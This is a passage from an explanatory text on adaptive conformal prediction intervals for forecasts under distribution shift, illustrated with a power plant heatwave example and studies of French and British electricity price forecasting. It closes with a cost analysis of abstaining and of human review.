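Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ is the rate the method uses to compute the interval at step $t$. $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the response fell outside that interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss lowers the rate, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises the rate slightly.

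The table shows the small tree during the first three hours of a heatwave at 38 °C. The tree predicts 444 MW, and its ten calibration residuals are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 MW. The target coverage is 80%, and $\gamma$ is 0.1.

| Hour | $\alpha_t$ | Margin | Interval | Output | Next $\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 9th residual, 9 MW | 435 to 453 MW | 411 MW (miss) | 0.12 |
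| 2 | 0.12 | 10th residual, 10 MW | 434 to 454 MW | 415 MW (miss) | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | infinite | infinite | 409 MW (hit) | 0.06 |

If the heatwave continues and the ten residuals stay the same, the method settles into a cycle of four infinite intervals followed by one finite interval that misses. Its coverage is exactly 80%, but every interval that contains the true value is infinite.

This odd result is consistent with the method's guarantee. For any sequence of data, the average miss rate over $T$ steps is within $2/(\gamma T)$ of the target. With $\gamma = 0.1$, that is one percentage point after 2,000 hours. The guarantee does not limit the width of the intervals or the number of consecutive misses.

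Adding new errors to the calibration set makes the method more useful. If the three heatwave residuals (33, 29 and 35 MW) replace three old ones of 10 MW or less, the ninth smallest residual becomes 33 MW, and the lower end of an 80% interval falls to 411 MW. A larger calibration set responds more slowly. With 500 stored residuals, at least 25 heatwave hours must be added before a 95% margin reaches the size of the new errors. Retraining the tree on the hot hours is better still, because the tree can then split above 24 °C and move the centre of the interval.

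With a large step size $\gamma$, the method reacts quickly but produces many infinitely wide intervals. Zaffran and colleagues tested it on simulated errors that were strongly correlated over time. With a target of 90%, coverage was 72.6% without adjusting the rate, 90% with $\gamma = 0.01$ and 92% with $\gamma = 0.05$. To avoid choosing a single step size, they propose AgACI, which runs the method with many step sizes and combines the results according to their recent performance.

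### Electricity prices before and after September 2021

Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, tested these ideas in a market that changed abruptly. They forecast French prices one day ahead, for five hours of each day in 2020 and 2021, using quantile forests, quantile boosting, two linear quantile models and an additive model that sums smooth curves. They trained every model on a moving window of recent data. In autumn 2021, electricity, gas and carbon prices all rose sharply and became much more volatile. The features that best explained electricity prices also changed, which suggests a conditional shift as well as unfamiliar inputs.

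Only the quantile forest and the additive model reached their target coverage before September 2021, and no model reached it from then on. An engineer who had tested the quantile forest on the 20 months before September, a sensible time-based hold-out, would have approved it just before its coverage fell below target.

Ordinary split conformal calibration, with a fixed miss rate and a window that moved forward each day, did not solve the problem for the forest or the linear model in either period, and it reduced the forest's coverage. One likely reason is that this method trains on the older part of the window and calibrates on the newer part, so with a four-year window split in half, the forest's newest training data were about two years old. Dutot and colleagues then retrained the model before each calibration day, so every calibration error came from a forecast one day ahead. This version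 reached the target before September. Afterwards, it restored the forest to about its original coverage and brought the linear model closer to the target.

AgACI improved coverage further after September 2021, but coverage still fell slightly short of the target. The best results came from applying AgACI to every model and averaging the models with weights based on their recent performance. At the 95% and 98% levels, quantile forests got more weight at the lower end of the interval and the additive model got more at the upper end. Dutot and colleagues link this to the additive model's ability to extrapolate, which is consistent with the fact that a quantile forest's upper end can't exceed the highest price in its training window.

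That limit matters less when high prices have occurred before. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) forecast British prices for every hour of 2025. They compared the 90% intervals from a neural network with those from a quantile forest refitted each week on the previous 364 days.

| Method | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, prices above £200/MWh | Average width |
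|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile forest | 0.917 | 0.71 | £36.6/MWh |
| Neural network | 0.895 | 0.12 | £32.5/MWh |
| Neural network, recalibrated daily | 0.900 | 0.19 | £34.1/MWh |
| Combination of three models | 0.900 | 0.65 | £32.8/MWh |

The forest did far better than the network on price spikes because its leaves still contained earlier spikes. Only 52 hours were above £200, so these coverage figures are rough, and they describe extreme prices rather than unfamiliar inputs. The daily recalibration, which used errors from the previous 60 days, corrected average coverage but barely helped with spikes because it moved the ends of the interval by the same amounts in every hour of a day. Combining the forest with the network and a linear benchmark kept most of the forest's advantage on spikes without making the intervals much wider than the network's.

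All these corrections require outcomes to be known soon after the forecast. Electricity prices are known within a day or two, but the long-term strength of concrete takes months to measure, and an engine's remaining life is known only when it fails. Even in the British electricity market, the calibration data ended two days before delivery. If a new regime began on a Monday, its errors would first affect the intervals for Wednesday, after the model had issued 48 uncorrected hourly forecasts. These corrections can't help with a one-off decision, such as approving a building design.

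### What abstention requires

In the first hours of a new regime, it is safer to abstain from predicting when a range check or density score flags the input. But someone still has to schedule the plant, so abstaining only helps if they have another way to decide.

One option is a fallback that the engineer prepares in advance, such as a physical model of the plant, a trend with a justified slope, or a deliberately low commitment. Another ordinary tree model trained on the same records would not work, because its predictions would also level off outside the training range. A second option is to have a person decide, which requires someone with relevant knowledge and enough time. Heatwave hours arrive together, so an engineer who can review two forecasts a day may have 24 to review. This workload is a realistic concern because weighted conformal prediction abstained on almost every extrapolated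 point in the engineering benchmark.

The costs in the scheduling example show when a review is worthwhile. Reviewing a heatwave hour saves €4,100, the difference between €5,200 and €1,100. Reviewing an hour for which the forecast was fine wastes €500. If $p$ is the share of flagged hours that are really like the heatwave, reviews pay for themselves when

$$4100\,p > 500\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 11%. The check can therefore raise eight false alarms for every useful one and still save money. If a review cost €3,000, it would save only €1,600 in a heatwave hour, and about two thirds of the flags would have to be right.

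A new measurement takes more work but also improves the model. In the materials search, the new measurements were quantum-mechanical calculations, which Meng and colleagues could run for any surface they chose. The plant's engineer can't choose the weather, but might obtain records from a similar plant in a hotter climate. Two hourly records, one at 36 °C and one at 38 °C, would be enough to give the example tree a new leaf that predicts about 413 MW, only 2 MW above the mean output at 38 °C. The tree would then split at 30 °C, halfway across the remaining gap in the temperature records. At 28 °C it would still predict 444 MW, about 11 MW too high, and a range check would no longer flag the hour because 28 °C would now be inside the training range.
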